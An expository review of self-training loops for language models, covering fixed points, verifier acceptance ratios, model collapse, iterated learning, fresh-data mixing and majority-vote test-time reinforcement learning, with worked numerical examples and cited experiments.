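# Fixed points of self-training loops and whether they track the truth

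## What a self-training loop is and what it would mean to settle on the truth

A self-training loop repeatedly trains a machine-learning model on its own outputs, usually after a selection step discards some of them. Most of these models are large language models, which assign probabilities to possible continuations of a text and answer by sampling from those probabilities. Training on a set of answers raises the probability of similar answers, so the model's current tendencies influence its later ones. After enough rounds the model may stop changing, but the answers it then gives may or may not be true.

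Developers build such loops partly because good human-written data is scarce and expensive. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add that a model that already matches its supervisors may have little left to learn from human feedback. Their definition of self-improvement rules out continuing human annotation but allows teacher models, automatic checkers and other outside components. A self-improvement loop can therefore take in a little or a lot from outside, and the amount matters a great deal.

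### The steps of the loop

In each round, the model generates candidate answers to a set of questions, a verifier selects among them by accepting, rejecting or scoring each one, and the model trains on the answers that remain. The verifier may be an answer key, a program, a proof checker, a person, another model or the same model, and it may be reliable or unreliable. A pseudo-label is an answer that a model produced and that training treats as correct. Some loops also add data from outside, such as new human writing or a fixed set of checked examples. A loop without selection retrains on the model's raw output, which can cause model collapse, a lasting loss of accuracy or variety.

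*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes a loop of this kind for writing software. The first model learns from 111 "gold" projects. In every later round, the previous model generates candidate projects, and those that launch cleanly under a strict automatic test join the gold projects, which stay in the training set throughout. Training then restarts from the original base model, so one round influences the next only through the training data.

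The choice of verifier matters a lot in that setting. A looser verifier, which checks only whether a project builds, accepted 887 of 888 candidates from the first model, but only 73 of those passed the strict test.

### Update map, fixed point, basin

The update map is the rule that turns the model at one round into the model at the next. Its input can be the model's full set of parameters, often billions of numbers, or a summary such as the model's chance of answering one question correctly. A fixed point is a state that the update map leaves unchanged. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use this definition in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* for whole networks of models that retrain on real data mixed with their own and one another's output.

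A fixed point is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. Wei and his co-authors prove a condition under which disturbances shrink roughly geometrically, so the loop converges to the fixed point from any start close enough to it. Keeping the weight on synthetic data low enough is one way to meet the condition. The theorem is local, assumes that a fixed point exists, and does not establish how close the start must be. A stable fixed point's basin of attraction is the full set of starting states from which the loop converges to it.

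### One question, two acceptance rates

All of this fits into a model with a single question and a single number. Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability p. The verifier keeps correct answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. In a large batch, a share ap of the answers is both correct and kept, and a share b(1 − p) is wrong and kept. If training makes the model reproduce the mix it was trained on, the new probability is

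p′ = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (a/b) × p / (1 − p).

Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the acceptance ratio a/b, so n rounds multiply them by (a/b)^n.

If p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, then 200 of 1,000 answers are correct and the verifier keeps 180 of them. It also keeps 240 of the 800 wrong answers, so the new p is 180/420, or about 0.43. The next two rounds give 0.69 and 0.87, so p keeps rising even though most of the first round's training data was wrong. The fixed points are p = 0 and p = 1. Near p = 1, each round cuts the remaining error to about a third, so that point is stable, and its basin contains every starting value of p above zero.

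When a = b, selection has no effect on the odds. Every value of p is a fixed point, but the loop doesn't return to any of them after a disturbance, so with finite samples p wanders at random. A model's own confidence can be a verifier of roughly this sort. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices, whose correct values are known. Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. With 50 candidates per problem, the closest one met that standard 60.4% of the time, but the one the model rated most probable did so only 19.2% of the time.

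When a is below b, the loop moves the model away from the truth. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, p falls from 0.8 to 0.57, 0.31 and 0.13 over three rounds, and the model eventually puts nearly all its probability on a falsehood.

A model that starts at p = 0 stays there for any a and b, because the verifier can only keep correct answers that the model produces. A model that starts slightly above zero can escape in principle. At an acceptance ratio of 3, p rises from 0.001 to above one half in seven rounds. But a batch of 100 samples at p = 0.001 has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a correct answer, so in practice a model can also get stuck at small positive values of p.

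In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze a closely related model for reinforcement learning, where training favors answers that score above their group's average instead of copying the ones that pass. The outcome depends on the difference a − b rather than the ratio, but the threshold is still a = b. If a exceeds b, the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero from any starting value below one; if b exceeds a, it rises to one. They tested this by training a three-billion-parameter language model on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping test verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

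| Keeps correct (a) | Keeps wrong (b) | a − b | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction flips where the theory predicts. But the runs covered only two passes through the problems, so they are much weaker evidence about where the loop ends than about which way it moves. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used the natural errors of real test suites instead of artificial coin flips, with a still above b. Wrongly accepted solutions did not multiply in any of three model families, but in two of them their share stayed flat instead of dying out, and it was also flat in a continuation at twice the length.

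### What the simple model leaves out

The rates a and b can change. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, reports that one verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, so b rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If a stayed at 0.9, the acceptance ratio would have dropped from 2.8 to about 1.1. The rates also differ between questions. The same verifier rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

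The outcome also depends on the training step. Feng and colleagues prove a theorem about a single round in which a classifier learns from binary labels that survived selection. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below 1/(1 + b/a), and perfectly wrong if it is above. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the threshold is 0.75. If the generator is wrong 80% of the time, 57% of the labels kept after one round are still wrong. The classifier learns whichever label is more common in the kept data, so it learns the reverse of the truth. The one-question model starts from the same numbers but reproduces the mix of kept labels, so further rounds of selection move it toward p = 1.

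Fresh data changes the fixed points. Suppose a tenth of each round's training data consists of correct answers from outside. If a = b, the error shrinks by a tenth every round and p goes to 1, even if it starts at 0. If the verifier is as misleading as before (a = 0.3, b = 0.9), the loop settles at a stable fixed point of p = 0.15 instead of falling to 0, so most of its answers are still wrong.

### Stable is not the same as best

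In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) make a related distinction outside self-training. They study predictions that alter what they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, default becomes more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces. Retraining on that data leaves the model unchanged.

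In one example, a model predicts the flips of a biased coin from a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, but the actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so the model's parameter θ affects the outcome. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so θ settles at μ/(1 − ε). The value with the lowest squared error is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2, retraining settles at 0.25, while the best value is 0.33. At 0.33 the predicted probabilities are slightly off, but the coin is easier to predict, and the total error is lower than at 0.25. Retraining from 0.33 would immediately move θ away from that value, because each round fits the current data without accounting for how the new θ will change the next data.

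The gap is tiny here (an average squared error of 0.1875 against 0.1833), but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal. The analogy to self-training is partial, because a model in a self-training loop usually changes only its own training data, not the true answer. In both cases, though, a fixed point guarantees only that the model agrees with data it helped to make.

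### Two tests for tracking the truth

Correctness alone is too weak a test of an endpoint, because an endpoint can be correct by luck. Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, describes a man who believes a stopped clock is going and happens to look at it when it shows the right time. His belief about the time is true, but he does not know the time.

A self-training loop can settle on the same answer whatever the truth is. Suppose a verifier for a yes-or-no question keeps 90% of "yes" answers and 30% of "no" answers regardless of the facts. The acceptance ratio of correct to incorrect answers is 3 if the truth is "yes" and one third if it is "no", but the loop ends at "yes" in both cases, with identical samples, acceptances and final models. Someone who checked only questions whose answer is "yes" would report a perfect result.

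So we also need to test whether a different truth would have led to a correspondingly different endpoint. An endpoint tracks the truth if it passes both tests. The second adapts a condition, usually called sensitivity, that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* states it, a person knows something by a certain method only if they would not believe it by that method were it false. Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, explain sensitivity as the ability to distinguish how things are from how they would be if the belief were false. They also note that Nozick paired it with another condition, that the person would believe the thing if it were true, and kept the word "track" for beliefs that meet both.

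The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains that most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge. The condition seems to imply that a person can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon, because if he were one, he would still believe he wasn't. This objection has little force against the test for loops, which checks whether an output depends on a fact and doesn't require a definition of knowledge.

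The second test is too easy to pass when the answer is a necessary truth. Blome-Tillmann observes in *Sensitivity Actually* that beliefs in necessary truths are sensitive by default, because there is no situation in which they are false. The product of 17 and 24 could not have been anything but 408, so a loop that reached 408 by favouring three-digit numbers that end in 8 would still pass. For mathematics, the sensible repair is to hold the method fixed and vary the question, for example by checking whether the same loop ends at 425 when run on 17 times 25.

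Whether a loop tracks the truth "by that method" also depends on where the method begins. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a two-way factual question with probability 0.6, because most of the human writing it learned from has the answer right. A loop that trains on the model's most frequent answer (majority voting) then takes that probability to 1. If the fact had been different, people would have written the other answer, the model would have started out favouring it, and the loop would have ended there. The process therefore passes both tests if the method begins with the human writing. But if we hold the starting model fixed and change only the fact, the endpoint stays the same. The tracking comes from the data that trained the starting model, while the loop itself does sharpening, which means it moves probability toward an answer the model already favours.

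A loop itself adds tracking if a different truth would have led the same starting model to a different endpoint. For a fact about the world, this requires an outside signal, which is information that enters during training from somewhere other than the model's own outputs or judgements, such as a measurement or an answer key that someone compiled by observation. Mathematics is less clear-cut, because a model can sometimes work out an answer it does not yet reliably give, though the information limit on closed loops bears on how much it can gain this way. The effect of an outside signal is visible on questions where the original writing was mostly wrong. If the starting model has p = 0.4 on such a question, majority voting takes p to 0, while a loop that keeps answers according to a sound answer key takes it to 1.

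## Retraining on unfiltered output

The simplest self-training loop has no verifier, so each model trains on everything the previous one wrote. In the one-question model this is the case a = b, where selection has no effect on the odds of a correct answer. Researchers study this loop mainly because developers could run it by accident when they collect training text from the web, where language models now write much of the text.

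### The first experiments

In the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on this real text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better. At a perplexity of 34, it is about as unsure of each next token (a word or piece of a word) as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.

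For each later generation, the researchers split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the current model write the next 64 tokens after every block. They trained the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. In one version, no original text remained after the first round. The paper gives the resulting performance loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which may mean an increase of 20 to 28 points, since a rise from 20 to 28 doesn't fit a starting value of 34. In the other version, a random tenth of the original text went into every round, and performance degraded only slightly.

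Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about revival architecture. The generation-five model listed languages, and the generation-nine model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Over the generations, the models produced more and more passages that were highly probable under the first model, along with a few that were extremely improbable under it.

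Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations instead of sampling at random, so the loop favored typical text from the start. Also, perplexity on Wikipedia measures resemblance to Wikipedia, and nobody checked whether the sentences were true.

In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained models to generate logical expressions, so a program could check every output. Their training set was 10,000 different expressions that evaluate to True, such as "not (True and False)". They trained a model with about 10 million parameters from scratch, sampled 10,000 expressions from it, trained a new model from scratch on those, and continued for 50 generations.

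Almost all the expressions stayed well-formed. The share of true ones dropped by around 20% in the first sample but recovered, and by generation 6 every expression was true. Meanwhile variety disappeared, which measuring truth alone would not have shown. Around 400 different expressions were left at generation 15 and fewer than 10 at generation 21, and from generation 39 the model wrote the same expression every time.

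In a shorter experiment with five runs per condition, Briesch and his co-authors started from expressions that were all false and got the mirror image of the earlier result. The share of false expressions first fell by around 20% and then rose to 100%. With an even mixture at the start, one run went quickly to all true, one went quickly to all false, one drifted slowly toward true, and two were still balanced after ten generations. The loop amplified whichever kind was in the majority. It did not track the truth, because a different truth would not have led to a different endpoint from the same start.

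The likely cause of the amplification is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its more probable options. Briesch and his co-authors set it to 0.8, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.8 = 1.25 before rescaling. For a choice between two options, this raises the odds to the power 1.25. If 80% of expressions are true, the odds are 4, and they become 5.7 after one round, 8.7 after two and 69 after five, when 98.6% of expressions are true. This calculation is crude, because temperature acts on single tokens and not on the truth of whole expressions, but it roughly matches the observed speed. It also fits the mixed starts, because even odds are 1, and 1 to any power is still 1, so the shares stay equal until chance makes one larger.

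### Chance alone leaves one answer

Even without beam search or low temperature, and even if each new model perfectly reproduces the proportions in its training data, the loop loses variety because every round trains on a finite sample.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyzes the case of two possible answers. If the current model gives the true answer with probability p, the number of true answers among n samples follows a binomial distribution with mean np. The next model's p is that number divided by n. On average p doesn't change, but any particular sample is likely to be a little off, and the next round starts from the shifted value without correcting it. Once a sample contains only one of the answers, later models never produce the other. The fixed points are therefore p = 0 and p = 1, and the loop is certain to reach one of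 them.

Because the expected share of the true answer stays at its starting value p, and the final share is either 0 or 1, the final share must be 1 with probability p. Shumailov and colleagues likewise show that, with any number of answers, each survives with a probability equal to its starting share.

With n = 10 and a starting share of 0.3, the first sample contains exactly three true answers only 27% of the time and none 2.8% of the time. In the long run, the true answer takes over in 30% of loops and dies out in the other 70%.

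To measure the speed, let variety be the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ, which is 2p(1 − p). Sampling adds a variance of p(1 − p)/n to the share, which multiplies the expected variety by exactly 1 − 1/n. In the example, variety starts at 0.42 and falls by a tenth per round on average, to 0.15 after 10 rounds and 0.05 after 20. Suresh and colleagues quote a bound from earlier work that implies the chance that both answers remain after 50 rounds is at most about 2%.

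With 10,000 samples per round, the same decay would take about 6,900 rounds to halve the variety, so drift is very slow for common answers and matters mostly for rare ones. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word that occurs λ times in the original data is still present after k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). A word that occurs 100 times has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds, while a word that occurs once has that guarantee for only one round. A fact that appears in very few documents is presumably as vulnerable as a rare word.

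Drift has an odd effect on accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the model gives the true answer to each with probability 0.6. Someone who samples one answer per question gets about 600 right, both before the loop and after it, because the expected share never changes. But someone who takes the model's most common answer starts with all 1,000 right and ends with about 600. The loop has destroyed the information about which answer was better supported. (On questions that start at 0.3, the most common answer goes from always wrong to right 30% of the time, for the same reason.)

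### A biased learner ends at its bias

Real models learn some patterns more easily than others, and their earlier training makes some answers more plausible from the start, so they don't simply copy proportions. Cognitive scientists had already studied this as iterated learning, in which each person in a chain learns from the previous person's output. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved the central theorem, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the argument.

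Every learner in the chain starts with the same prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the hypotheses before seeing any data. It sees data from the previous learner, updates by Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities (the posterior), and generates data from that hypothesis for the next learner. Alternating between drawing a hypothesis given data and drawing data given a hypothesis is a standard algorithm called Gibbs sampling. Its long-run distribution over hypotheses is the prior, regardless of what data the first learner saw.

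Suppose there are two hypotheses, A with prior 0.8 and B with prior 0.2, and B is true. Each learner sees one observation, which has a 90% chance of pointing to the hypothesis that generated it.

- If the observation points to B, the posterior for B is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.
- If it points to A, the posterior for B is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or about 0.03.

The first learner sees real data, so it adopts B with probability 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.63. The second learns from the first and adopts B with probability 0.43. The probability is 0.32 for the third learner and approaches 0.2 as the chain continues. If A were true instead, the probability of adopting A would start at 0.91 and fall toward 0.8. Either way, learners far down the chain hold A 80% of the time and B 20%.

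A single chain here keeps switching between hypotheses, but the proportion of time it spends on each becomes fixed. Of the learners who follow a B-holder, 37% switch to A, and of those who follow an A-holder, 9% switch to B. In the long run A-holders are four times as common as B-holders, so switches in the two directions are equally frequent.

More data per round slows convergence to the prior but does not prevent it. With five observations per round instead of one, the first learner adopts the true hypothesis B 97% of the time, and the gap to the prior takes about 17 rounds to halve instead of about one.

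The exact match to the prior depends on learners sampling from the posterior. If they always adopted the more probable hypothesis, then in this example each would follow its one observation, and the chain would spend half its time on each hypothesis. If the observations were only 70% reliable, every learner would adopt A no matter what it saw. The original data is lost whether learners sample or choose the more probable hypothesis.

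A language model's closest equivalent to a prior is the combined effect of its architecture, its training method and what it learned before the loop began. If it first learned from good human writing, this prior may well favor true answers, but the loop itself adds no further connection to the truth.

### Tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths ran such chains on OpenAI's GPT-4 by prompting it, without retraining. In one task, they told the model a man's current age, had it predict his lifespan, and then drew the next age at random between 1 and that prediction. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. For judgments about the strength of causes, the chains stopped changing measurably after seven or eight steps, and the results looked similar to those from human participants.

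If these endpoints are GPT-4's priors, they should help to predict its other judgments, and they did, but only a little. For causes that produce an effect, predictions based on the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's judgments, against 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlation was 0.79 with the recovered prior and 0.72 with the uniform one, but the recovered prior had a slightly larger average error.

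In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of landing heads, and its estimate then generated the next ten flips. Most chains ended near 0 or 1, far from the true value for an ordinary coin, which is close to one half. Human chains behave similarly. But an unbiased learner that reported the observed share of heads would also end at 0 or 1, because this is the drift process with n = 10. The task therefore can't distinguish a prior for lopsided coins from sampling noise.

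Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the idea by retraining two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, for ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and they fine-tuned the original base model on those passages to produce the next model. Restarting from the same base gives every learner the same starting bias, as the theorem requires.

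The loop made language more regular. In English, the share of regular verb forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by generation 3, while "went" mostly survived to generation 10. The models also lost rare sentence constructions much faster than common ones, with the rarest quarter keeping 32% of its original diversity and the most common quarter keeping 88%. "Wringed" is wrong English, so the models' bias toward simple patterns overrode correct data in this case.

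The most relevant comparison is between two starting datasets, one of natural text and one of artificially regular sentences. It measured how closely similarity of meaning corresponds to similarity of grammatical form.

| Starting data | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificially regular text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, as expected if the endpoint depends on the learner and not on the data. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the scores were still falling at generation 10. Neither loop had clearly reached its endpoint, and the scores may have been close only temporarily. The models also sampled at temperature 0.8 and dropped the least probable tokens, which makes rare forms less likely whatever the learner's bias. The lower temperature can't be the only cause of the rise and fall, which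 also appeared at 1.0 with a slightly later peak. Guo and colleagues describe the link to Bayesian learners as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that the bias of a simplified type of neural network can lead generations of learners to stabilize on a structured dataset rather than a degenerate one.

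### Does anyone train this way?

The main objection to the early collapse experiments is that they discard the old data. On the web, model output accumulates alongside human writing instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, and later theory mostly supports them.

The difference between replacing old data and accumulating it is clearest when the task is to estimate an average. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which each round's data scatter around the previous estimate. If new data replace old, each round adds an independent error of the same size, so the variance after t rounds is t times that of the first estimate. If data accumulate, round t supplies 1/t of the data, so its error shifts the estimate by 1/t as much and adds 1/t² times the first estimate's variance. The variance relative to the first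 estimate is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the variance is 10 times the original under replacement and 1.55 times under accumulation.

The same reasoning applies to the two-answer example with n = 10 and a true share of 0.3. The original ten answers, three of them true, count as round 1, and each later round adds ten more. Round t then multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/(10t²), starting with 0.975 in round 2. Over infinitely many rounds, expected variety falls by about 6%. The share ends at a random value, typically between about 0.2 and 0.4, and both answers remain.

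This is encouraging for fidelity, meaning closeness to the original data, but it has no bearing on truth. If 70% of the original answers were wrong, a perfectly faithful loop would keep giving wrong answers 70% of the time. Accumulation also doesn't improve fidelity. Amin and colleagues point out that ignoring all the synthetic data and keeping the first estimate would do better, with a variance of 1 instead of 1.64.

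*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extends the positive result to a broad class of models fit by maximum likelihood, the standard method. Under smoothness conditions, every model up to round T stays close to the original distribution with high probability, as long as the sample size per round grows at least as fast as a power of the logarithm of T. This holds even as real data's share of the training set shrinks toward zero.

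Barzilai and Shamir also construct cases where accumulation fails. In one, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model family allows a small amount of probability elsewhere. The first model fits well but puts roughly 1/(4n) of its probability between 2 and 3, where n is the number of new samples drawn from it. The chance that at least one sample lands there is therefore roughly the same for any n. When one does, the best fit within the family puts a tall spike on that point, so the second model is badly wrong. Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial. The constructions rely on tiny changes in parameters causing huge changes in the distribution, and Barzilai and Shamir doubt that collapse under accumulation is possible without this.

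Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, finding that even a small share of synthetic data can do serious damage. As Barzilai and Shamir explain, they study a different setting, where a fixed source that differs from the real one labels part of the training data and there is no loop. A bigger dataset doesn't help there, because the amount of bad data grows with it. The result is a fair warning about mixing in data from a persistently wrong source. Whether a self-training loop becomes such a source depends on how far its model has moved from the original data.

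### Fresh data in every round

Accumulation keeps old human data, but a loop may also keep receiving new human data. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that this changes the loop's long-run behavior. Without fresh data, the loop ends at a single random point, as in the drift example. If a fixed share of the data is fresh, however small, the loop keeps fluctuating and its long-run average equals the original distribution. Borkar calls this second outcome degeneration because each model is still noisier than one trained only on real data.

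How much noisier is a question that Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, answer exactly for a simplified language model. If a share α of each round's n samples is fresh and older data are discarded, the long-run squared error is the initial error divided by

1 − ((n − 1)/n)(1 − α)².

With 1,000 samples per round, the error settles at 5.2 times its initial value for α = 10%, 48 times for 1%, and 1,000 times with no fresh data. So Borkar's "however small" is true of the average, but quality still depends heavily on the amount of fresh data.

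The error can also fall to zero if the sample size grows without limit, even when the share of fresh data shrinks, provided it shrinks slowly enough. A share of 1/t and a sample size of t² in round t are sufficient. With no fresh data, growing samples can keep the error near its initial value but cannot reduce it below that value.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (2026) finds that, under its model of normally distributed data, gradually reducing the real share always fails in the long run, and a constant share does better for the same total amount of real data. Bakshi and Chakraborty are more optimistic about shrinking shares, but the difference may be due to sample size. With a fixed n, their formula also gives an error that rises toward the fully synthetic level as α goes to zero.

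Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In practice they stop slightly early for numerical reasons, which leaves a little blur. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) prove that, even if the learning is otherwise perfect, a loop with a constant fresh share α converges to a unique distribution. This fixed point is a mixture of copies of the original data, blurred once, twice, three times and so on, with weights α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on. At α = 0.1, the average sample has been through ten rounds of blurring.

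As α approaches zero, this limit approaches pure noise, whatever the data were. The blurring therefore acts much like the prior in a chain of Bayesian learners. The less fresh data the loop receives, the more its endpoint reflects the process instead of the world. However, the blur stops compounding if the stopping point moves closer to the end in each round and converges to it.

All the results so far on accumulation and fresh data concern fidelity to the original data, which is useful when those data are true. A loop with fresh data will reproduce errors in the source as closely as it follows changes in it.

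### When wrong labels become permanent

Amin and colleagues also prove a result about truth, in a setting where a learner classifies examples and a correct rule exists. The first round's labels are all correct. In each later round, every new label comes from the previous model with probability α and from the correct rule otherwise, and the learner can't tell which source produced it. The learner keeps the data from all rounds and always picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

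The steady supply of correct labels eventually overcomes an early mistake when α is below one half, but above one half the mistake can last forever. In their example, one type of case makes up only 1/n of the population, so for large n it has about a 37% chance of not appearing among the first n examples. If it doesn't appear, the learner has to guess, and may guess wrong. After a wrong guess, each new label for that case repeats the mistake with probability α and corrects it with probability 1 − α. The learner changes its answer only if the correct labels catch up in number with the wrong ones.

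The lead of wrong labels over right ones is a random walk that tends upward when α exceeds one half. The chance that it starts upward and never returns to zero is 2α − 1. If 60% of new labels are synthetic, a wrong guess is permanent at least 20% of the time, and if 90% are, at least 80%. The false belief affects only rare cases, which make up 1/n of the population here, but it persists even though 40% or 10% of the incoming labels are correct and independent of the model.

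The failure comes from the learning rule, not from a lack of information. Amin and colleagues give two learners that reach the correct rule for any α below 1. The simpler one occasionally publishes a model that labels at random, and trains only on labels collected in the following rounds. The synthetic labels in those rounds are right half the time, so the correct label always has a majority. At α = 0.9, 10% of the labels come from the true rule and another 45% are correct by chance, so 55% are correct.

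The second learner compares each label with its previous model's prediction. If the two disagree, the label must have come from the correct rule. If they agree, the model could have been right, or the label could have been copied from it. The learner therefore treats disagreements as confirmed errors and everything else as unlabeled, and uses an existing method for learning from such data to find where the previous model was wrong.

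Both learners pass the second test for tracking the truth, because a different correct rule would have produced different disagreements and a different endpoint. Both rely on the outside labels always being correct, and the second also requires the value of α. Its error after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√((1 − α)nt), so reaching a given accuracy takes about ten times as many examples at α = 0.99 as at α = 0.9. At α = 1 the guarantee no longer holds, because new labels then depend on the correct rule only through the model's earlier answers.

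## Rewarding the majority answer

The easiest verifier to add to a self-training loop is a vote. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the responses that agree with the most common answer. This requires no correct answers or other outside signal. Test scores often rise a lot anyway, but the rise is weaker evidence than it seems that the loop tracks the truth.

### How test-time reinforcement learning works

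The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025). "Test-time" means that the model trains on the same questions that will later test it, but without their answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question, sampled at random.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
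3. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. Half of the 64 responses go into training.
4. The update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The updated model then votes in the next round.

Zuo and colleagues tested this on three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. These are the accuracies of a single response before and after training:

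| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3% | 34.8 → 56.6% | 60.5 → 80.5% | 31.8 → 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |

The gains are large in mathematics and small in science. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as fast as it did when the researchers rewarded the true answers to the test questions.

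Some of this improvement probably does not come from better mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 36.3% of the MATH-500 problems of middle difficulty but only 25.9% of the easiest ones, where its responses averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems with an average of 624 tokens. The untrained model may therefore often have been able to solve a problem but failed to state the answer within the limit. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar concern about seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of those papers reported starting accuracies well below the official or standardized figures, so training may mainly have taught the models to handle the test format.

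### Two answers and three samples

In the simplest case a question has two possible answers and the vote has three samples. The model gives the correct answer with probability p. It draws many groups of three answers, each group votes, and training makes the model reproduce the mix of winners. The correct answer wins if all three samples are correct, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The new probability is therefore

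p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Setting p′ equal to p gives p(1 − p)(2p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. Their stability depends on the slope of the map, 6p(1 − p), which is the factor that multiplies a small deviation each round. At 1/2 the slope is 1.5, so small deviations grow by half every round and the point is unstable. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so both are stable and the loop converges to them very quickly.

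| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Every start above 1/2 is in the truth's basin of attraction, and every start below 1/2 is in the falsehood's. The two rows are symmetric because the vote doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

We can also describe the vote by its acceptance ratio, a/b. A correct sample agrees with the winner unless both other samples are wrong, so a = 1 − (1 − p)². In the same way, b = 1 − p². The ratio is 1.31 at p = 0.6, exactly 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.4. A vote is therefore a good verifier only for questions the model already tends to get right.

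Voting over more samples leaves the boundary at 1/2 but makes the shift away from it more abrupt. With 65 samples instead of three, a starting probability of 0.4 falls to about 0.05 in one round.

### When wrong answers disagree

Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers. The correct answer then only has to be more common than each individual wrong answer, not all of them combined, so the boundary can be far below 1/2.

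At the extreme, no two wrong samples ever agree. The correct answer still wins a vote of three when two or three samples are correct. If exactly one is correct, which has probability 3p(1 − p)², all three answers differ, and choosing among them at random picks the correct one a third of the time. This adds p(1 − p)² to the earlier formula and gives

p′ = p + p²(1 − p).

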